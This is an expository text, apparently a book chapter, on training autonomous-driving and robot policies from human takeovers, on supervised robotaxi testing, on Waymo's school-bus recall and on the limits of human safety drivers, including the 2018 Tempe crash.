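DAgger is awkward for a human expert in a moving car. In its simplest form, the policy drives while the person turns a wheel that has no effect. The other form switches control at random between the policy and the person, who feels the switching as steering lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that people adapt to such a lag, often by overcorrecting, as pilots sometimes do when trying to steady an aircraft. The labels then record how the person compensates for the lag instead of how they normally drive.

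In *human-gated DAgger*, the driver decides when to take control. The policy drives until the driver thinks the car is in danger. The driver then takes over, brings the car back to safety and hands back control. The computer records labels only during this recovery.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car, an MG GS, which had to weave between virtual parked cars on a two-lane road. One person, who could see the simulated road, corrected the policy with an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the car. All the policies started from the same 10,000 recorded human actions. In the final test, the policy trained by plain copying left the road six times and hit one virtual car. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one virtual car, and the human-gated policy did neither.

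The published rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. Kelly and colleagues accept that this is too little for firm conclusions and treat the result as a reason for more real-world testing. The policy also received its lane position and the distances to the obstacles as numbers, so the test provides little evidence about differences between simulated and real cameras. Kelly and colleagues add that their method is unsuitable wherever the person cannot quickly recognize danger and react to it.

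A driver can take over in time to keep the car safe but too late to show the policy how to avoid the error. Suppose the policy starts to drift and the driver takes over a second and a half later. At ten commands a second, the policy has issued 15 wrong commands that no one labelled, and the recorded examples begin near the edge of the lane. The next policy learns how to return from the edge but not how to stay away from it. DAgger would have labelled all 15 commands, and its linear bound relies on labels for every state the policy visits. On a real road, the driver can't rewind to the start of the drift the way ParkingWorld's operator could.

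### Blame for the steps before a takeover

*Proxy value learning* tries to pass some of the blame back to those earlier steps. It trains a value network, *Q*, like the one in the previous section, but without a reward. At every step of a takeover, the network receives a label of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action that the policy wanted to take:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}\left[I(s)\left(\left(Q(s,a^{\text{human}})-1\right)^2+\left(Q(s,a^{\text{policy}})+1\right)^2\right)\right]$$

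As before, *I* is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. On all steps, including those that the policy drove without help, training also pulls the value of each action toward the discounted value of the next one:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\rightarrow\; \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Suppose γ is 0.99 and no other terms matter. An overridden action has a value of −1. The action one step earlier gets −0.99, and the state ten steps earlier gets about −0.90, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. At ten steps a second, the value two seconds before the takeover is still about −0.82. The policy therefore learns to avoid both the command that made the driver take over and the drift that preceded it.

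But this works only as long as the policy would still choose the overridden action. Once the policy has learned to do what the person did at that point, the value there is +1 and the state ten steps earlier gets about +0.90. The method then no longer penalizes the drift, and the driver has to take over earlier next time to correct it. The method can also penalize good driving. If a cyclist swerves without warning and the driver takes over, the second before the swerve gets the same −0.90 as a second of drifting. Many uneventful encounters with cyclists would reduce this error, but a few hours of training may not include many.

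Unlike Hug-DRL, this method doesn't require anyone to write a reward, so a driver's wider pass around a cyclist gets +1 even if nobody thought to reward the extra space.

### Training from scratch on real machines

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used proxy values to train a vehicle on the campus of Tianjin University in China. Their method, H-DSAC, estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. They first compared it with other methods in the MetaDrive driving simulator, where a person could take over with a steering wheel. The other methods included PVP, an earlier proxy value method, and DSAC, the reinforcement learning algorithm underlying H-DSAC, which used a hand-written reward and no human intervention.

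| Method | Total training steps | Human-driven steps | Trips completed | Crashes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 83% ± 5 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 80% ± 3 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 30% | 2.1 |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 77% ± 9 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |

H-DSAC's three-point lead over PVP is within the reported spread, and each figure comes from only three training runs, so the table doesn't show that H-DSAC completes more trips. The difference in crashes is clearer. HG-DAgger did much worse, although the person drove more than twice as many steps. This is consistent with the problem of late takeovers, since HG-DAgger learns nothing from the steps the policy drives, but the methods also differ in other ways.

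The best argument for human correction is that collisions during simulated training fell from about 7,400 with DSAC, which had no human guidance, to about 32 with H-DSAC, which did. Nobody could train the unguided policy on a real street. Even 32 collisions would be far too many for a real vehicle, although the simulated roads were unusually full of obstacles, and a person who drove all 50,000 steps had 23 collisions.

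The vehicle learned from scratch on the campus, with no practice in simulation. It trained for 100,000 steps at ten a second, which is 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues report about two hours. For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, it behaved almost at random and the operator took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but at an unsteady speed. Takeovers rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps it could complete its training route unaided.

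In later tests the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian on that route. On a second route, where it had never trained, it drove around an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy intersection. These examples show what it can do, but not how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues don't report the number of test runs, the speeds, the collisions or near misses, or how any other method did on the same roads. They do show that takeovers became less frequent during training, but this would also happen if the operator became more tolerant.

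The campus test also can't show how much training in simulation first would have helped. Researchers could test this fairly easily, because the vehicle converts its LiDAR readings into 240 distances, much as MetaDrive does. They could start some training runs from a policy trained in MetaDrive and others from an untrained policy, then compare how many takeovers each needs.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) did quantify their results in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, though on much smaller machines. They also trained from scratch, using a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. Their method, PVP4Real, combines proxy values with an imitation term that pulls the policy toward the person's actions. They chose tasks that depend on noisy camera images and human behaviour because both are hard to simulate.

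One task was to drive down a corridor 2.5 metres wide using only colour and depth images. Training with human corrections took 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision. For comparison, a second policy learned to copy about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each policy had 20 trials in each of four conditions. In an empty corridor, the corrected policy succeeded in all 20 trials and the copying policy in 5. The corrected policy also did better with obstacles (17 against 10), with a person walking around (18 against 9) and when someone suddenly stepped in front (20 against 12). The copying policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall.

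In the other task, the robots had to follow a person. When the person turned sharply away, which nobody had done in training, the legged robot kept up in all 20 trials, while the policy trained to copy demonstrations lost the person every time. Peng and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations rarely showed the person leaving the camera's view, whereas human corrections covered such moments.

These trials support the argument behind DAgger, that a policy needs examples from its own mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about cars. The robots made five decisions a second, and at that rate a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 2.8 metres between decisions. Twenty successes in 20 trials are also compatible with a true success rate of about 84%, and the delivery robot failed two of its 20 trials with a moving person.

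### Correcting a policy that comes from a simulator

The campus vehicle and the small robots were not trained in simulation, so their results don't show whether correction can close a performance gap. TRANSIC addresses this question directly. Jiang and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to do four parts of assembling a small table, then ran the policy on a real arm. An operator watched and used a 3D mouse to move the arm when it got stuck or made a mistake.

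The computer recorded the arm's position before and after each correction, and a second network learned to predict the difference, Δ. Together with it, the researchers trained a gate, *g*, to decide when the correction is needed. The command that the arm finally carries out is

$$a = a_{\text{sim}} + g(s)\,\Delta(s)$$

where *g* is 0 or 1. In a car, if the simulation-trained policy steered 4 degrees left where the driver steered 6, Δ would be 2 degrees left. The original policy doesn't change, and it drives alone whenever *g* is 0.

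Jiang and colleagues kept the original policy fixed because retraining the whole policy, as HG-DAgger does, on a few dozen corrections tended to make it lose what it had learned in simulation, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. With one such method, performance on three of the four tasks stopped improving early and then began to fall as the researchers added more human data.

The operator made 1,043 corrections over 227 attempts. Afterwards the arm succeeded in 81% of trials, with 20 trials for each task, averaging 75% higher than methods that retrain the whole policy. When a person instead of the gate decided when to apply the learned correction, the average was only slightly higher, at 82%. Results varied widely between tasks, and more corrections didn't guarantee success. The arm steadied a tabletop every time after 62 corrections, but inserted a part in only 45% of trials after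 489.

TRANSIC also deliberately widened the reality gap in five ways, including errors in perception, a faulty controller and changed dynamics. Its method averaged 77% across these settings, while the best rival averaged 18%. This is probably the clearest evidence that people can correct for different kinds of gap without first identifying them.

Human correction explains only part of TRANSIC's success. Jiang and colleagues also used matched simulated and real scans of objects while training the original policy, so that it would respond to both in the same way. Without this step, average success fell from 81% to 55%. TRANSIC also needs a simulation-trained policy that already works reasonably well. Finally, a robot arm on a table can hold still while the operator decides what to do, but a car in traffic cannot.

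Work on correcting real robot arms continued after TRANSIC. Yu and colleagues, who built the parking simulator in the previous section, describe two systems published in 2025. HIL-SERL combines recorded demonstrations with live human corrections, and they credit it with near-perfect results on several dexterous tasks. π*0.6 uses human corrections to refine a policy to handle unfamiliar scenes better. Success with arms may not carry over to vehicles. Yu and colleagues trained ParkingHIL in simulation, with its data organized like HIL-SERL's, and it parked the real car only 65% of the time.

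The closest equivalent for driving is the ground vehicle from Nanyang in the previous section, but its researchers published no success rates. The trials on the Ford van in Madison could have supplied data for a better test, but the researchers used the safety driver's interventions only to score the policy. They could instead train a correction on one day's interventions and repeat the trials on another day, with and without the correction. The difference in results would show how much of the van's performance gap a safety driver can remove.

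### Workload and disagreement among operators

A person who corrects a policy has to watch it the whole time and do some of the driving. In MetaDrive, H-DSAC's operator drove for 30% of the steps. Li and colleagues call the demands on operators an obstacle to using such methods on a large scale. Attention can also lapse over a long session.

The vehicle could reduce the person's workload by requesting help when its policy is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues built their policy from several networks and measured how much the networks' commands differed. They set a threshold at the average disagreement during the most recent quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. They propose that the car hand control to a more cautious program when disagreement exceeds the threshold. But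 networks trained on the same drives can all make the same mistake without disagreeing, so a person would still have to watch for such mistakes.

Operators also disagree with each other and with themselves. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022), even an expert may act differently in the same situation, because people also act on what they remember. If operators steer left around a stalled car in half of the labels and right in the other half, a policy that minimizes squared error steers toward the average, straight at the car. Proxy values don't average the two paths, but conflicting labels can cancel out. If one driver overrides every pass on the left and another overrides every pass on the right, both actions collect equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, and the values give the policy no basis for choosing between them.

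Developers can use a network that represents several alternatives instead of their average, as TRANSIC's correction network does. They can also agree on rules with the operators before training starts. When Jiang and colleagues trained TRANSIC on noisy corrections, the arm succeeded in 61 of 80 trials, compared with 65 without the noise, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests the method tolerates some careless corrections. It would be less likely to tolerate a habit that all the operators share, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

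### Bystanders, short routes and rare events

Training a policy on a road exposes other people to it before it can drive. The campus vehicle behaved almost at random for its first 17 minutes, with only the operator to stop it. Researchers can skip most of this phase by starting with a simulation-trained policy, as TRANSIC does, although the policy will still make mistakes nobody has seen before. They can also drive slowly or train on a closed track. Kelly and colleagues used virtual obstacles and stopped their tests when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area.

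These precautions remove some of what the real road was meant to provide. A virtual car has no human driver who might pull out, and a policy that never meets real pedestrians can't learn from a person's corrections around them. A closed track still has real brakes, tyres, sunlight and sensor noise, so it makes sense to correct the errors they cause there first and add other people once the policy handles the vehicle reliably.

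The amount of driving is a bigger limitation. At 20 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would cover about 56 kilometres in 2.8 hours. That is enough to correct a braking delay, because the delay affects every stop. But serious accidents are too rare to expect one in that distance, so a safety driver is unlikely to get the chance to correct how the policy responds to one. Correction on the vehicle therefore works best for faults that are always present, and developers still need simulation for rare events.

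Some constant faults don't need human correction either. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the real car, the policy proposed a short path, and a conventional controller turned it into steering, throttle and brake commands 50 times a second. The controller compensated for the car's dynamics and delays, so the policy didn't have to learn them. Human corrections are more valuable where engineers can't easily specify the right behaviour, such as how early to slow down for someone standing near a crosswalk.

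With short training, the policy may also learn the route instead of how to drive. For example, if the only stop sign on the route comes just after a bend, the policy may learn to stop after bends. The second campus route is some evidence against this, but it was on the same campus, and the vehicle received its next 30 checkpoints and instructions such as "turn left" in advance. A stronger test would use roads in another town, with the number of attempts and takeovers published.

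Each correction also changes the policy that the operator has been watching. H-DSAC trains while the vehicle drives, so a policy that yielded to a pedestrian in the first hour may behave differently at the same crossing in the second. The operator may then trust it too much because of how the earlier version drove. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the policy fixed during each drive and training it afterwards. Before the next drive, they can test the new version on the old situations in a simulator, where no one is hurt if it has forgotten a skill.

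## The case for supervised driving on public roads before driverless release

A few hours of correction on a real vehicle can fix a fault that shows up at every stop, but not one that shows up once a month. Robotaxi companies deal with this by driving far more. If a company runs 100 cars with safety drivers, and each car covers 100 miles (160 kilometres) a day, an event that happens once in 100,000 miles will turn up about every ten days.

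The companies argue that engineers can only simulate problems they have thought of, while driving on public roads also exposes the policy to problems they didn't anticipate. A safety driver limits the harm from the policy's mistakes. As those mistakes become rarer, the company removes the driver in stages, usually starting on a closed track and a small set of streets, and lets employees ride before the public.

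### How a takeover becomes a software update

This driving is useful only if the company can turn it into better software. Developers do this in a repeating cycle, which a single hypothetical takeover can illustrate.

The cycle can start in shadow mode, before the policy controls anything. Suppose that in one month the company's drivers slow down 60 times for someone pushing a bicycle along the edge of the road, and the policy would have slowed down only 20 of those times. The engineers now know which situation to investigate, but they leave for later the question of whether the other 40 cases were dangerous, because the drivers may just have been polite.

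Some weeks later, the policy is driving one of the cars at 36 kilometres an hour (10 metres a second), with a safety driver at the wheel. A woman pushing a bicycle moves into the lane ahead to get around a van's open door. The policy keeps its speed. The safety driver brakes 25 metres away from her. The woman looks up and steps back behind the door, and the car stops.

The car can't upload everything it records. If its sensors produce a gigabyte a second, 100 cars on eight-hour shifts produce about 2,900 terabytes a day, nearly all of it uneventful. The car therefore saves a clip only when a *trigger* occurs, which is a condition that engineers have set in advance. Common triggers are a takeover by the safety driver, hard braking, a near miss, or a difference between the outputs of the policy in control and a newer version running in shadow mode. Triggers miss mistakes that the car doesn't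 detect as unusual. For example, if the policy drives smoothly into a street that a new sign has closed to traffic, and the safety driver also overlooks the sign, the car saves nothing.

Next, someone has to work out why the driver took over. The reason might have been a missed pedestrian, a wrong prediction about another car, an ambulance, a jerky ride or the end of a shift, and some of these need no repair. In this clip, the software had located the woman and her bicycle correctly, so better cameras wouldn't have helped. But it predicted that she would carry on in a straight line, because nearly everyone with a bicycle in its training data was riding.

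To find out whether the takeover was necessary, the engineers also rerun the scene in a simulator without it, but the reality gap can make the result misleading. Suppose the policy would have started to brake only 10 metres from the woman. If the simulator replays her recorded movements, she has stepped back behind the door by then, so the car misses her and the takeover looks unnecessary. But she stepped back because the safety driver braked, which doesn't happen in the rerun. If she keeps walking and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it hits her at about 16 kilometres an hour. Even if the simulator has her keep walking, simulated brakes that were 30% too strong would stop the car 40 centimetres short of her, and the engineers would record a success.

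Developers can simulate many versions of the encounter, in which the pedestrian steps back, freezes or walks on, and count the safety driver's takeover as justified if any realistic version ends in a collision. To decide which versions are realistic, they need to know how people react to a car that doesn't slow down. The fleet's own recordings rarely show this, because the safety drivers brake.

One clip will hardly change a policy that has learned from millions, so the engineers search their stored recordings for similar scenes and use the 60 from shadow mode. They add simulated variations, with a taller van or a child instead of a woman, and replay all of these more often during training. If they overdo it, the new policy may brake even for bicycles chained to lamp posts.

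Engineers look for such side effects through *regression testing*, running the new version through a library of old situations to check that the update hasn't broken something that used to work. Suppose the new version stops for the woman in every variation but brakes for no reason in 30 of 10,000 old scenes. The engineers adjust the training and try again. However, the library only covers situations that somebody has stored, and a closed-loop run through it has the same weaknesses as any other simulation.

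Finally, the company installs the new version on part of the fleet. If five of the 100 cars get it first, they cover 7,000 miles in two weeks. That is enough to reveal needless braking that happens every 200 miles, but the cars may not encounter something as rare as a person walking a bicycle around a van door.

### Taking the safety driver out

Nuro, an American company that makes driving software, has begun driving without anyone at the wheel. Its software runs in an electric Lucid SUV that Uber plans to offer as a robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. The companies had tested the car with a driver behind the wheel since December 2025, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. In the spring, Uber employees in San Francisco began ordering rides with a safety operator still on board, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin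 employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Niro-Uber Robotaxi Moves to Employee Test Rides in SF* reports that Nuro had 100 of the cars collecting data and testing in several parts of the country at that point.

In May 2026, California gave Nuro a permit to test without an operator in two counties, by day or night, at up to 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. The companies announced driverless tests on public roads about six months later, in late November. Nuro also ran empty cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, where they faced crossing pedestrians and vehicles that failed to give way, as Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) reports. Employees are to ride in the driverless cars next, and the public in the first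 quarter of 2027. The public launch was originally due by the end of 2026, but Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said the company needed to refine the product and complete its final permits.

A company that releases cars in stages can stop, or go back a stage, before a fault affects many people. In Houston, the planned second market, the cars still have operators. However, a new stage often changes several things at once. Uber's employees rode with operators in San Francisco, while the driverless tests are in the suburbs of Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Starting there makes sense, but success in Sunnyvale wouldn't show that the cars can drive without an operator in San Francisco. Infobae also reports that the driverless cars have better hardware and software than the ones that carried operators, so part of the supervised record comes from an earlier version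 of the car. The press accounts give no takeover rate at which the companies decided to remove the operator, so outsiders can follow the order of the stages but can't check the reasons for moving from one to the next.

When a company removes the operator, it also loses takeovers, which are among the most useful triggers in the cycle. It then has to find mistakes through near misses, requests for remote help, and complaints from other people.

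In London, the law strongly influences when the safety driver can be removed. Waymo had dozens of cars there by January 2026, with safety drivers on board, mapping streets and collecting data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes a city with traffic on the left and a medieval street plan full of buses, cyclists and jaywalkers, so there is a lot to learn. The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* reported that Waymo said in January it intended to launch a fully driverless service by the fourth quarter.

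Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but it was still unused in September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). London's first robotaxi service, which Uber runs with Wayve's software, had licensed its cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. The driver's presence therefore doesn't show whether Wayve's policy still needs one. In October, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) was still discussing the criteria on which the city should consent to such services, including road danger and how the cars deal with emergency services. Waymo's timetable therefore depended on a permit as well as on its driving.

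### Learning on customers' cars

Tesla sells a driving system that car owners supervise themselves. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's evaluation of traffic-law violations by that system covers nearly 2.9 million vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*. If one in ten of those vehicles used the system for 10 miles a day, together they would cover 2.9 million miles a day. Waymo's driverless fleet covered about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. Tesla owners would therefore encounter rare events much sooner than Waymo's fleet, and in places where no company would send its staff.

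Recordings from owners' cars are harder to use than those from safety drivers. A safety driver follows instructions and can explain afterwards why he took over. An owner may take over because the car was about to hit something, because it was slow, or because she decided to stop at a shop, and the engineers often have only the recording to tell these apart. Owners also decide where to use the system. If they switch it off before difficult junctions, the company will have very little data from those junctions, even after millions of miles of motorway driving.

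School Transportation News reports that Tesla's updates in 2025 and early 2026 improved how its system detects school buses' flashing lights and stop signs. As evidence, it mentions users' videos of cars that stop and wait. The videos can't establish a failure rate because nobody knows how many buses were passed by cars not shown in them.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a much better documented test of whether data from the road can fix a known fault. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. In September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator drove around such a bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency noted that Waymo's software had driven more than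 100 million miles and judged it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

The news from Atlanta led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review video from its own bus cameras. It found a series of violations that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November it had counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road, the district wrote in a letter that NHTSA published.

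Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

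The school bus failure supports the companies' argument that driving on real roads reveals failures nobody thought to simulate. A car illegally passing a school bus to accommodate the bus is not an obvious case to test. But an update introduced the fault after 100 million miles of driving, so that earlier driving could not have revealed it.

Supervised driving with the new release might well have missed the problem with school buses too. If the whole fleet committed two violations a week over two million miles, the rate would be one per million miles, and a supervised trial of 100,000 miles would have had about a one in ten chance of meeting one. Any road tests before 20 August would also have fallen largely in the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Targeted driving would have worked better, because a safety driver who followed a school bus on its rounds in term time could meet dozens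 of stops in a day.

Once Waymo knew about the problem, it went through much of the cycle described above. Its field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. A company committee approved a special update on 30 October. After validation, Waymo installed it in steps from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. In December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

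### Whether the fix worked

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet. Waymo had received a twentieth citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

Early that month the district offered Waymo its parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The cameras then caught further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo said it had seen "material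 improvement" since its software update.

Austin recorded too few violations to confirm or refute that. Excluding holidays, there were about five weeks of school between 17 November and 12 January, with at least five violations. That is about one a week, down from 1.5, and a drop of that size could easily be chance.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo with human drivers and said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive a second one. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since most people meet few school buses and its cars are on the streets all day. But a person who gets a fine can change at once, whereas all of Waymo's cars run the same software and keep the same fault until an update reaches them.

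Waymo said the parking lot session was meant to collect data on light patterns and conditions. Such data can help a car recognize when a bus has its signals on. According to the recall, however, the problem was a decision about whether the car was in the way, which is hard to reproduce in a parking lot without traffic.

The violation on 12 January happened differently. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

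This case looks like the September ones in a list of violations, but here the car had stopped and asked for help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Retraining the policy on September's clips wouldn't prevent that human error. If a company used such answers as training labels, it could teach its cars that a bus with flashing lights has no active signals.

The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating". Waymo argued that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If it withdrew them, people would make some of those trips in human-driven cars. Five other vehicles also passed the same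 bus on 12 January. Waymo's argument about average risk is reasonable, but an average over all driving doesn't show that the cars are safer beside a school bus.

Waymo did restrict its service over other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, it limited freeway driving until it had a remedy because its cars could enter closed construction zones. It also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because the cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to another NHTSA recall notice. Both steps return the policy to a smaller operational design domain while engineers work on a repair. Avoiding stopped school buses would have required a far larger cut in service, about eight hours of every school day, because the buses stop on ordinary streets.

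In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

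Both statements can be true. Waymo put the faulty release on most of its cars in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before it finished installing the fix. The year after the fix had roughly 35 school weeks, so even if the fix had cut weekly incidents by two-thirds, more of them would have come after it than before. Most of Austin's first 24 violations came before the fix was complete, so NHTSA's majority must include many incidents from later months or other cities, or ones that Austin's cameras didn't catch.

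The lack of citations since March is the best evidence of improvement. At one a week, Austin alone would have issued about 20 in the school weeks since then. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who reviews the video, so Waymo's cars may have passed other buses without being cited. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet each month, how many they pass, and how many of those passes follow a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

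## Can a human supervisor catch the policy's errors in time?

Human correction on a real vehicle and supervised testing on public roads are safe only if the supervisor stops the policy's mistakes before they hurt someone. At low speed there is usually time. The Ford van in Madison, whose safety driver intervened in 4 of 20 trials at the stop sign, was limited to 15 kilometres an hour, or about 8 metres in two seconds. A car travelling at 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour covers 40 metres in that time. A late takeover is also less useful for training.

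### Why watching is harder than driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to leave people with the work they do worst. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where engineers automated whatever they could because they considered operators unreliable, then relied on the same operators to step in when the automation failed.

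She gives several reasons why this works badly. Vigilance studies, which tested people on sentry duty and similar tasks, had found that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for months is nearly a beginner when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. An operator also needs to know what has been going on. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A safety driver whose mind has wandered may have two seconds to work out what is happening and respond.

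Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a car's steering slowly develops a pull to the right, the policy may steer further and further left, and the supervisor sees a car going straight until the policy can't correct any more.

Bainbridge concluded that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic. She wrote that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

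A safety driver has some advantages over a plant operator. A street is more interesting than a panel of steady dials, so the half-hour limit on attention may not apply exactly. The driver can also see that a pedestrian is in the way without checking the policy's calculations. But the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews studies of simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and reports a consistent finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They also detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. Researchers call this *automation complacency*, and it implies that supervision may get worse as the policy improves.

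### How a better policy can crash just as often

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every dangerous error leads to a crash unless the supervisor catches it. Then

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \text{dangerous errors per mile} \times \text{share of errors missed}$$

If a policy makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1 in 100 of them, the car crashes once in a million miles. Engineers might then improve the policy so that it makes a dangerous error only every 100,000 miles. If the supervisor, who now has very little to do, misses 1 in 10, the car still crashes once in a million miles. If the supervisor's attention slips further, the car crashes more often than it did with the old policy.

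| Miles per dangerous error | Share missed | Takeovers per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 8 | 2 |

A supervisor who covers 100 miles a day would face a dangerous error about every 100 working days with the first policy. With the improved policy, the supervisor would face one every 1,000 working days, or about once in four years, and might stop expecting one.

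The company would see takeovers fall from 99 to 9 per million miles and might conclude that its testing had become much safer. It might then raise the speed or cut the crew, even though the crash rate hadn't changed. The supervisor in the second row is still worth having, because without one the improved policy would crash ten times per million miles.

These numbers are illustrative, and the share of errors that real supervisors miss is hard to measure. Most missed errors probably end harmlessly, for example because the pedestrian jumps back, so somebody has to find them in the recordings. A company could plant errors to test its drivers, but Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a computer that fails more often. Drivers who expected planted errors would probably also be more alert than drivers who hadn't seen an error for a year.

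### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone inside. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

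| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognizes an emergency | |
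| 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object and failed to predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

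When the software finally recognized the emergency, it did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms. The pause was also meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, not just make it less severe.

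When the one-second pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the brakes had needed 0.2 seconds to take effect, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 14 miles (23 kilometres) an hour instead of 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour.

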